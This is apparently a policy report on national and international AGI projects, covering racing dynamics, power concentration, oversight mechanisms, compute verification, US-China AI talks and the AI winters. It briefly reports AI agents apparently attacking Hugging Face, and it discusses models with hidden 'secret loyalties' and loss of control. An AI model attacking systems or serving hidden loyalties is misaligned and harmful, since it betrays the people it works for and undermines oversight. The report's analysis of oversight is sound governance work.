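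A single US project would still have a Chinese rival. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, cutting the number of teams from six to two raises the safety level from 0.33 to 1 if enmity stays at 0.5, but only to 0.5 if each remaining team considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. The leaders of a project founded to beat China could well have that attitude. Forethought also suggests that they might find it politically harder to pause than private companies would, even with a larger lead.

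### China's arrangement and likely response

China combines private development with strong state direction. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI train competing models. The state sets national goals, invests in chipmakers and AI companies, and requires developers to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. State bodies also hold small stakes with special rights in some technology companies. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. SpaceNews reports that the U.S.-China Commission considers state-led investment a main reason for China's progress in advanced technology.

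China still fits the private scenario, because its companies own their models and compete, but it has much more soft nationalisation than the United States. The Chinese government could also merge its companies faster, because it would not need a new statute or have to defend its orders in independent courts, as the Pentagon did against Anthropic. China's main constraint is the supply of advanced chips, which American export controls restrict.

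Merging American AI projects could prompt China to merge its own. Pooling American chips would speed up the American project, but Forethought thinks bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might also speed up and try harder to steal models, so the effect on the American lead is uncertain. Forethought's best guess is that the race would intensify.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence is self-defeating. It rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this. But if China's leaders understand it, they will see an American project as a threat to their country's survival and may attack it before it is finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres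 and chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited.

According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of such an attack in only three ways:

- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean, in which case the United States has no need to race.
- The United States keeps its progress secret, which is unlikely because large data centres and their power use are hard to hide.
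- China believes it has a good chance of winning, in which case the race is so close that neither side has time for caution.

Security good enough to keep out spies would stop China from copying American work to keep up, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) also warned that a Manhattan Project for AI could backfire (Fortune, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tried to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The AI Safety Newsletter, in an issue also called *Superintelligence Strategy*, explains that rivals would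 have reason to do this whether or not the project succeeded, because a country that controlled a superintelligence could threaten them and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Hendrycks also told Lawfare that an American project could not count on a large lead.

China would also fear a superintelligence built by a private American company, so a merger would not create this danger. But a merger could increase the danger if the government openly described the project as a race for military superiority.

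### Whether both countries could hold back

Katzke and Futerman argue that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but would rather race than hold back alone. Their example gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets nothing.

Suppose the United States believes that China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%.

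The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 12 points instead of 2, the United States would do better to race whatever China did. Both countries would then race and get 1 point each when they could have had 10, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think 2 is closer to the truth, since even the winner would risk war, losing control of its AI and losing its democracy. An official who thought these risks were small would choose a higher number.

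They also show how a sensible government could still choose to race. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build its own. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, which would probably require a reliable way to check what China was doing.

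The argument applies only if superintelligence arrives suddenly. If AI improves gradually, Katzke and Futerman expect other countries to keep up, so being first would not be decisive. China would then have less reason to attack an American project, and the United States would have less reason to have one.

### Concentrated power

The most serious objection to a national project is that it could give a few people control over everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies pose the same danger, because a chief executive with a superintelligence could overthrow the government. He argues that the American military already has the force to seize power, and that a long tradition of laws, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders stops it from doing so. He would rather trust those institutions than a company's board.

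These institutions work partly because a president needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. Aschenbrenner writes that a chief executive planning a coup would not need employees to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president in charge of a national project could be in the same position. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that a superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that its operators could not override, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. They doubt that a rushed, secret project would have time to work out what those principles should be.

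Forethought identifies several ways a single project would add to the danger. It would have no American competitor with similar models, and fewer outside experts would be able to detect a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency in an AI to serve a particular person. The project would also have less commercial reason to sell its best models, so the rest of society would have weaker AI to defend itself with. Its leaders could promise to share access and submit to checks, but they could break those promises more easily than a company that had to keep its customers.

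Events in 2026 make this objection more convincing. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which it could do because it was a separate company. Employees of a national project could object or resign, but no independent supplier would be left to refuse. Officials could also classify accidents, which would make it harder for the public to learn about them.

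Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the companies would do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, though it stresses how uncertain the question is. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought the chance was 50%, and that regulation would not slow the companies down, might reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for more caution. But they would also need to believe that a national project would be more cautious, and its military purpose is a reason to doubt that.

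Some designs fall between one project and several. For example, Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then give several private companies access to models close to the frontier, which they would adapt and sell. Many people would then have good AI while the government supervised the most dangerous stage.

### Priorities and safety features

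Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national project safer, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea. She announces four priorities for the project but describes only three. Its leaders should keep estimating how hard it is to align AI, so that they can stop if they are not on course to succeed. They should also keep open the option of giving up the race. And they should plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use an American advantage without violence and without provoking an attack. She also recommends seven safety features.

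**Reporting.** Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training compute had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. This would prevent bad news from being held back at lower levels. Urgent reports could use a system modelled on CRITIC, an American intelligence network that cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take their case to an expert panel, anonymously if they wished, and Congress would strengthen legal protections for whistleblowers.

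**Emergency stops.** Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. This is meant to keep a dangerous run from continuing while managers debate it. Halts longer than about an hour would need approval from increasingly senior people, which would limit how long a saboteur could stop a run. The president could also order a halt.

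The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before training begins and before its own researchers start using a model. To continue, the team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be needed. A government in a hurry would be strongly tempted to lower the standard instead of pausing.

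A board of civilian experts with binding authority would judge the project's safety cases, and consequential decisions would need more than a simple majority. The board would prevent the project's managers from approving their own work. During the Manhattan Project, a panel of physicists could only advise on the use of the bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal power over training and internal use, and considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the closest existing model. But Trump dismissed one of that commission's members in June 2025, so a president might be able to dismiss board members who withheld approval.

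**Audit and risk monitoring.** An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Both teams would be separate from management, to keep people who want to proceed from adjusting the estimates. The estimates could still be badly wrong, because nobody has a proven method for making them.

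**Intelligence and crisis planning.** A separate office would track China's progress and plan for crises such as a stolen model, a threat of war or an attempted coup inside the project. It would be independent of the people building the AI, who would have an incentive to exaggerate China's progress. The office would help prevent the United States from racing when it has no close rival. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks.

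A national laboratory would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, including controls built into chips. This would prevent a situation in which two governments both wanted to stop but neither could trust the other to do so. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for monitoring nuclear tests in 1988, while they were still rivals.

**Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have over the project's research and how much they could speed it up, so that the research doesn't move faster than people can supervise it. If AI made research 30 times faster, for instance, people might need to do at least 30 times as much checking.

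Most of these features deal with accidents, theft and war. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power out of scope, apart from a plan for dealing with an internal coup. That plan covers insiders who rebel against the government, but not a president who uses the project lawfully, or nearly lawfully, against political opponents.

### Policy priorities

Congress should create any national project by statute, before officials build one through contracts and emergency powers. The law could require Senate confirmation for the project's leaders, give a small group of cleared members from both parties full access to its work, and end its funding each year unless Congress votes to renew it. Secrecy would limit public debate, but it need not exclude Congress as it did during the Manhattan Project. Legislators would need their own technical staff to avoid relying on the project's account of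 its work.

Internal reports should go to people outside the project as well as to its leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. If this official had to send serious warnings to Congress within days, a project director could not simply ignore them. Outside evaluators with security clearances could give a second opinion.

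Stopping a run should be easier than continuing it. The president and the board should each be able to halt a run, and any member of the technical staff should be able to halt one for a short time. Restarting should require the board's approval. To protect the board's independence, Congress could allow the president to dismiss its members only for misconduct, although the courts might not uphold such a limit.

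Limits on domestic use are the most important addition to Hastings-Woodhouse's list. Congress could ban the project from using its models for elections or for propaganda or mass surveillance directed at Americans, and require a court order before police or intelligence agencies used them against a person in the United States. An 1878 law restricts the use of federal troops as police, but Congress wrote it with soldiers in mind. Independent experts should also test the models for secret loyalties, and the models should refuse clearly illegal orders.

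Congress, the courts and private companies should have access to models not far behind the project's own. Forethought proposes requiring a leading developer to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. This rule, if applied to a national project, would stop the executive branch from getting too far ahead of everyone else, but each sale would give foreign spies another copy to steal. The government could reduce that risk by keeping the weights on secure servers and selling only access to the models.

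## Proposals for an international project

Supporters of an AGI project run jointly by several governments hope that member countries would have less reason to attack it than to attack another country's project, and that a single president would find it harder to use against opponents. No group of governments has started such a project. The published designs differ mainly in who could join, who would make the decisions, and what would happen to AI developed outside the project.

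### Five designs

Two of the designs copy older organisations. Twelve European countries set up CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to share the cost of research that none could easily afford alone. Members pay roughly according to national income, each has one vote on the governing council, and the laboratory publishes its results. An AI version would pool money for computing clusters, either among Western allies or among all willing countries.

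The analogy with CERN works for cost but not for secrecy. CERN can employ scientists from rival countries because its discoveries have no obvious military use, whereas spies would badly want a frontier AI model. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, asks how a laboratory with staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, could prevent theft. He also doubts that such a laboratory could work as fast as a company.

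Intelsat was a consortium of governments, founded in 1964, that built a global network of communications satellites. Members invested in it, earned a return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The United States dominated at first, but other countries gained power over time. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers this model to CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. The philosopher William MacAskill bases a design on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, though he is not confident in every detail. A small group of democracies would found the project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban frontier training outside the project.

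The Intelsat analogy also has weaknesses. The United States needed partners for its satellites because an international phone call required a ground station at each end. An American AI model works without any foreign partner, although its chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. The competing network that the Soviet Union and its allies built, Intersputnik, did Intelsat's members little harm, whereas a rival's superintelligence might harm them greatly.

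*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. The laboratory would start with models no more capable than existing ones, try to prove them safe, and increase their capabilities only if it succeeded. A treaty would ban large training runs everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same consortium and argues that, with a global cap on computing power, its researchers would not have to race.

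*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. It would be based on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies received access according to their contributions. The partnership would train one model as a pilot, then decide with each new generation of chips whether to pay for a larger cluster. If the project went well, chipmakers would sell it their best chips first, so companies would have to join or settle for smaller models.

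Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies but encourage people and governments around the world to buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. His proposal is closer to the private scenario, because governments would not jointly run anything. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was a small step towards the proposal.

| Design | Members | Owners | Votes | Chips | Outsiders | Benefits |
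|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN model | Allies, or all willing states | Member states | One per state | A shared site | Free to compete | Results open to all at CERN |
| Intelsat model (MacAskill's version) | A few democracies at first | Members, by investment | By investment; 52% for the US | Control divided among members | No frontier training | Returns to members; incentives for outsiders who cooperate |
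| MAGIC | Open to all states, ideally including the US and China | Member states | Not specified | A neutral country | No large training runs; no advanced chips for states that stay out | Shared fairly among members |
| Belfield's partnership | The US and democratic allies | Governments and companies | The US decides after consulting | The United States | China excluded and short of chips | US first, then partners |
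| Bostrom's Open Global Investment | Investors worldwide | Shareholders | By class of share | Partly spread across countries | Free to invest, and to compete unless governments stop them | Profits to shareholders; taxes mainly to the host |

### Votes and profits

The United States would probably not accept one vote per country in a project that relied on its companies and chips. Belfield considers consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by contribution, and expects the US government to reject all three because it would fear gridlock or being outvoted. His design would allow allies to object or leave, but would not give them the power to make decisions.

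With the 52% of votes that MacAskill proposes, the United States could carry any decision that needed a simple majority. If important decisions needed two-thirds, as some did at Intelsat, it would also need support from partners holding nearly 15% of the votes. Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rules, a serious omission from a plan to give one institution a monopoly.

Bostrom separates votes from profits. In his illustration every share earns the same profit, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Suppose a company issued a billion shares as follows:

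| Class | Shares | Share of profits | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 90% | 900 million | 31.1% |
| B | 99 million | 9.9% | 990 million | 34.3% |
| C | 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 million | 34.6% |

The owners of any two classes could outvote the third. If the company then issued another million Class C shares, their owners would have 51% of the votes but only 0.2% of the profits.

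Bostrom would let anyone buy Class A shares but might reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. He suggests that no country should own more than perhaps 20% of the company. If Chinese investors bought 20% of the shares in the table, all in Class A, they would receive 20% of the profits but only 7% of the votes. That might satisfy a pension fund, but a government that feared an American superintelligence would care more about votes than profits.

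Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would still be fairer than a US national project. He uses the Gini index, on which 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. He puts global share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, and a project that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else at 0.96. But these figures apply to his design only if every share has the same vote. With three classes of shares, control could be far more concentrated than profit.

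### Where the chips would be

A government can seize chips on its own territory, so the chips' location affects how much the members' votes count. Belfield proposes putting the clusters in the United States, under the protection of American security agencies. An ally that quit the project because of an unsafe training run would leave the chips behind. It would still have some leverage if it supplied parts or machinery for the next generation of chips.

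Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral site and suggest Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. However, Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts of power, which is most of the electricity Singapore now uses. The project would therefore need a larger neutral host than Singapore, or would have to be much smaller than the companies it replaced.

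Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries and perhaps installing remote switches. For example, nine countries could each hold a digital key, and the data centres would run only while they received signals from at least four. Any six countries could then shut them down together, but no country could do so alone. Foreign investors might well want this protection after June 2026, when the US government cut off all foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Spreading out the data centres would weaken security, because each additional site gives spies another target.

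### Outsiders and the sharing of benefits

Creating one of these organisations would not by itself end the race. Bostrom points out that countries could join a CERN for AI and keep their own projects, so a monopoly would require a separate agreement to close those projects. If the United States and China were willing to sign one, they might also accept some other arrangement, such as shares in a single company. He concedes that they might find it easier to give way to a joint public project than to an American corporation.

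Hausenloy and colleagues hope that shared benefits would persuade countries to accept a ban. Their consortium would first share scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost little to pass on. They offer no formula for dividing the much larger gains from automating work. Under their security rules, staff would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. This would strain members' trust, because governments would have to give up their own AI without full access to the laboratory's work.

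Belfield suggests either giving users in member countries online access to the models or sending copies to licensed organisations there, much as a central plant could supply uranium fuel to power stations. Inspectors would have to ensure that nobody copied the models or retrained them for dangerous purposes. Under Bostrom's design, the host country would collect most of the corporate tax, which gives other governments a reason to prefer a project modelled on Intelsat.

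### Belfield's rankings

Belfield ranks three kinds of Western project on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

| Project | Legitimacy | Security | Safety | Avoiding races | Avoiding conflict | Preventing misuse | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| National | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Allied | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria. But ranks do not show how large the differences are, and because races and conflict are closely linked, a national project is marked down twice for nearly the same weakness. Feasibility also deserves more weight than the other criteria, because a project that never starts has none of the other advantages.

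Belfield ranks the allied project first for legitimacy because several elected governments would take part. Yet he expects the US government to make the decisions, so voters in the other countries would have little say. The nine countries he names as likely members have about 9% of the world's population, compared with 4% for the United States alone. The allied project probably deserves to rank first, but only narrowly.

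**Racing.** Belfield expects the allies to have such a clear lead in chips and talent that they could proceed carefully. He also thinks China would worry less about a surprise attack, since American leaders would have trouble hiding one from their partners. Against the first argument, Katzke and Futerman warn that a country with no hope of winning may attack instead. The second depends on the allies seeing what the chips are doing. If they had continuous access to the project's training records, they could notice a secret run, and the project could pass some of the evidence to China. If Washington merely informed its allies of its decisions, China would have little reason to feel safer.

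**Security.** In 2024 no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, or the higher levels needed against states. Government protection would therefore help, but a purely national project would have fewer people to vet than an international one. Belfield acknowledges the example of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union. He proposes keeping the clusters in the United States under American guard. This is sensible, but it gives allies less control, which weakens the project's claim to legitimacy.

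### Agreements to limit AI

Governments could also restrict AI development without developing AI jointly. Barnett and Scher argue for a global halt, but first want countries to create an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development. A government unsure about a halt could still support this step, since it would keep the option open.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has proposed an agreement called Plan A. It too would have countries restrict AI development without merging their projects.

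Such agreements avoid some of the hardest questions about a joint project, such as who hires the scientists, who owns the models and how to divide the profits. No new institution would gain a monopoly on superintelligence, either. But members would gain little except safety, and any of them could restart development quickly if it withdrew or cheated.

A limit that let capabilities rise slowly might attract more countries than a complete halt. Such a limit would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find out whether anyone had trained a new model and also judge how capable it was.

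### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would first need to know how many advanced chips exist and who has them. It helps that many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, Belfield notes that the nuclear goods under international export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording each sale in a registry and checking chips at random.

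If a country had secretly moved 1% of its million registered chips, an inspector who asked to see 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the country had moved only 0.1%, the chance would fall to 26%, and the inspector would need to check about 3,000 chips to raise it back to 95%.

Random checks cannot find chips that never entered the registry. China is developing its own chips and has ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it can buy under licence, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times). An agreement would therefore need inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as records from Western suppliers.

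The lower the legal limit on the size of training runs, the smaller the clusters inspectors have to find. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, 100,000 of them would take about a month to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and would draw around 100 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A run of that size would take 1,000 chips about a month, and they would draw about as much power as a large office building.

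Better algorithms would make the problem worse. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, the limit would have to fall to about a thousandth of its original level within ten years. A single H100 could then complete a banned run in a month. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their limit over time, but a halt lasting decades would probably have to restrict research into algorithms too. That would be much harder to inspect, because it is easier to count chips than to tell whether a few mathematicians are doing banned research.

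Enforcement would also require checking what legal chips were doing. Belfield describes an auditor sending a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which protects commercial secrets but also leaves room for cheating, since an owner could claim that the chip was serving customers. Modern training makes that claim more plausible, because models often learn by producing huge numbers of answers, much as they do for customers. The rules would also have to apply to the total work done across different sites and times, or a developer could split one large run into many small ones.

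Belfield points to the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces despite deep distrust. This is encouraging evidence that rivals can design equipment and procedures that both accept. But START inspectors mainly counted missiles and warheads, and a software change can't turn a permitted missile into a forbidden one, whereas it can switch AI hardware from a permitted use to a forbidden one.

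### The United States and China after Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to limit AI development. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York but kept chip controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI".

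The White House did not say when the US–China communication channel for AI incidents would start, which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November Bessent described plans to discuss testing models before release, keeping humans in control and reporting serious incidents directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not mention whether the channel was working.

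Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Chinese accounts support it only in general terms. China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)), and the official Chinese summary included a promise of more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

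TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to define a "major" operation and decide how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approved hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's recommendation would be involved, but might not be making a real decision. Even a precise rule would cover only how armies use AI, and both countries could still train any AI system they liked.

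Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In September Trump had put the American lead at a year or more and refused to slow down. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", yet he also reportedly said that both leaders wanted AI regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies. Even then, a joint project or a global halt would still be a long way off. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

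### Middle powers

Middle powers are countries with considerable economic or diplomatic influence, though less than the United States or China. Many have joined AI coalitions, but the two largest are each centred on a superpower. The Standard's opinion column *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes both. Pax Silica, led by the United States, has 26 signatories and aims to secure AI supply chains. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, has 37 members, mostly developing countries. Neither is a joint AGI project, and Pax Silica's declaration is not binding.

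Countries in one bloc can still cooperate with the other, and Kazakhstan belongs to both. Within days of signing a Pax Silica declaration in November, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore discussed practical cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing.

Belfield considers whether America's allies could build frontier AI without the United States. They have Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. Funding is also a problem. Belfield cites reports that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, or at most €20 billion a year. Four American companies planned to spend roughly 30 times that annual amount on data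 centres and other capital in 2026.

Middle powers have more influence as suppliers. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan negotiated together, they could offer continued supplies in return for votes in an American project or access to its safety records. Threatening to withhold supplies would be risky for countries that need American military help, so the threat would work better as a condition for joining than as a way to stop a project already under way.

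### Policy priorities

Channels for reporting AI incidents should come first because they need no treaty and no agreement on who should build AGI. The United States and China could each name an office staffed around the clock, agree on a short list of incidents to report, and hold regular drills. The list should include stolen models and AI agents that attack systems abroad. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, the Chinese government could have spent that week believing the US government had attacked it.

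Washington could not have corrected the mistake before OpenAI did, because it had received no warning to pass on. Compulsory incident reporting at home would therefore make the international channel much more useful. Officials would also have to keep the channel open during trade disputes, when each side may be tempted to suspend it in protest.

Governments should also pay for verification research now, since they could not negotiate a credible limit without it. Allies could start with a shared chip registry and test inspections of their own data centres, with one team trying to hide a training run and another trying to find it. The results would show how low a limit inspectors could enforce. China and the United States could later test the same equipment together, as the Americans and Soviets did with methods for monitoring nuclear tests. Some of this work could help smugglers or governments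 that want to cheat, so the teams should be careful about publishing the weaknesses they find.

Countries that want a joint project should settle the terms of membership before it trains its first powerful model, because the United States will have less reason to share control once it has the chips, the staff and a working system. The terms should specify which decisions need more than a simple majority, who can stop a training run, and what happens to a member's money and access if it leaves. Every member should also be able to have its own cleared experts inspect the training records, since an ally without that right could be paying for a national project that it has no power to stop.

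## The AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s

AI has been through two declines, known as winters, which are the best historical evidence on how governments behave when AI falls short of expectations. In the first, American and British funders cut support for research after official reviews in 1966 and 1973 found little practical benefit. The second began in the late 1980s, when a commercial market collapsed and large government programmes missed their goals.

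### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In the 1950s and early 1960s, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for research on translating Russian scientific papers by computer. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. The committee asked whether the government needed machine translation, then compared its quality and cost with those of human translation.

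ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that there was no shortage of translators. One government translation service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words. The Air Force's machine translation system cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, because people had to correct its output, and an average document took 109 days. In a separate test, readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower and scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations. The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation.

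ALPAC wanted the government to keep supporting the underlying science. Its chairman proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. By ALPAC's count, the agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years, or $2 million a year, so he was asking for more money for a different purpose. He explained in a covering letter that he had written the proposal because he feared that people who read only the report would end support for computational linguistics as well as machine translation.

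Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, credits the committee of that name with ending substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Winfred Lehmann, who led a project at the University of Texas, recalls in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that funding was "abruptly cut off". But Hutchins notes that Lehmann's project continued until 1975, and that a project at Georgetown University had lost its funding in 1963, before the committee met.

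Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that agencies had already been cutting spending for four or five years. The Air Force's figures only partly support this. Its funding fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, jumped to $2 million in 1964 and dropped to $680,000 the next year. The report probably ended a programme that some sponsors already doubted.

ALPAC was right about the machine translations of its day, but Hutchins faults it for considering only American officials' and scientists' need for translations from Russian and ignoring the demand for translation in international business.

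### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed text. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called "Building Robots", was supposed to connect the other two by imitating human abilities in simplified settings, such as a table of toy blocks.

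Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in A and C, and much less in B. He thought A and C could stand on their own, so without good results in B there was little reason to treat AI as a single field.

Lighthill blamed many of the failures on the "combinatorial explosion", the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a robot has ten options at each step, there are 10 billion possible ten-step plans, which a computer checking a million a second could search in under three hours. Searching every 20-step plan would take it about three million years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could search plans only three steps longer. According to Lighthill, programs escaped this problem only when they contained detailed human knowledge of the task. His best example was DENDRAL, an American program that used chemists' knowledge to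 work out the structure of molecules.

The council may have wanted a negative answer. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that it commissioned the review to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) similarly credits the historian Jon Agar with showing that Lighthill was strongly steered. The review is therefore poor evidence that the council assessed the field fairly, but Lighthill's technical criticism was still sound. Mathematicians were then finding that many central problems in AI were inherently hard to compute.

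An editor's overview published with the Lighthill report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among British academics and the council. Research continued on a smaller scale until a review in September 1982 led to new funding under Alvey, a national computing programme.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

According to some accounts, Lighthill's criticism spread to the United States and caused cuts there too. Haigh thinks this is unclear, because American funding was changing for another reason. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, from funding work without a direct military purpose. The agency had reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. Its later grants came with more conditions.

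Haigh doubts that the field as a whole shrank. The AI special interest group of the main American society for computer scientists grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. References to AI in books also became more common during the 1970s.

But joining a society costs little, and a new member might be a student or a programmer with no research grant. The membership figures are therefore good evidence of growing interest but weak evidence about funding. Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories, whose researchers later wrote most of the memoirs, may have suffered. A few institutions probably had a hard decade while AI spread to many others.

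### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The next boom was based on programs full of human knowledge, which Lighthill had identified as the exception. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had helped create DENDRAL, promoted expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down rules, ran them on test cases and returned to the specialist whenever the program made a mistake.

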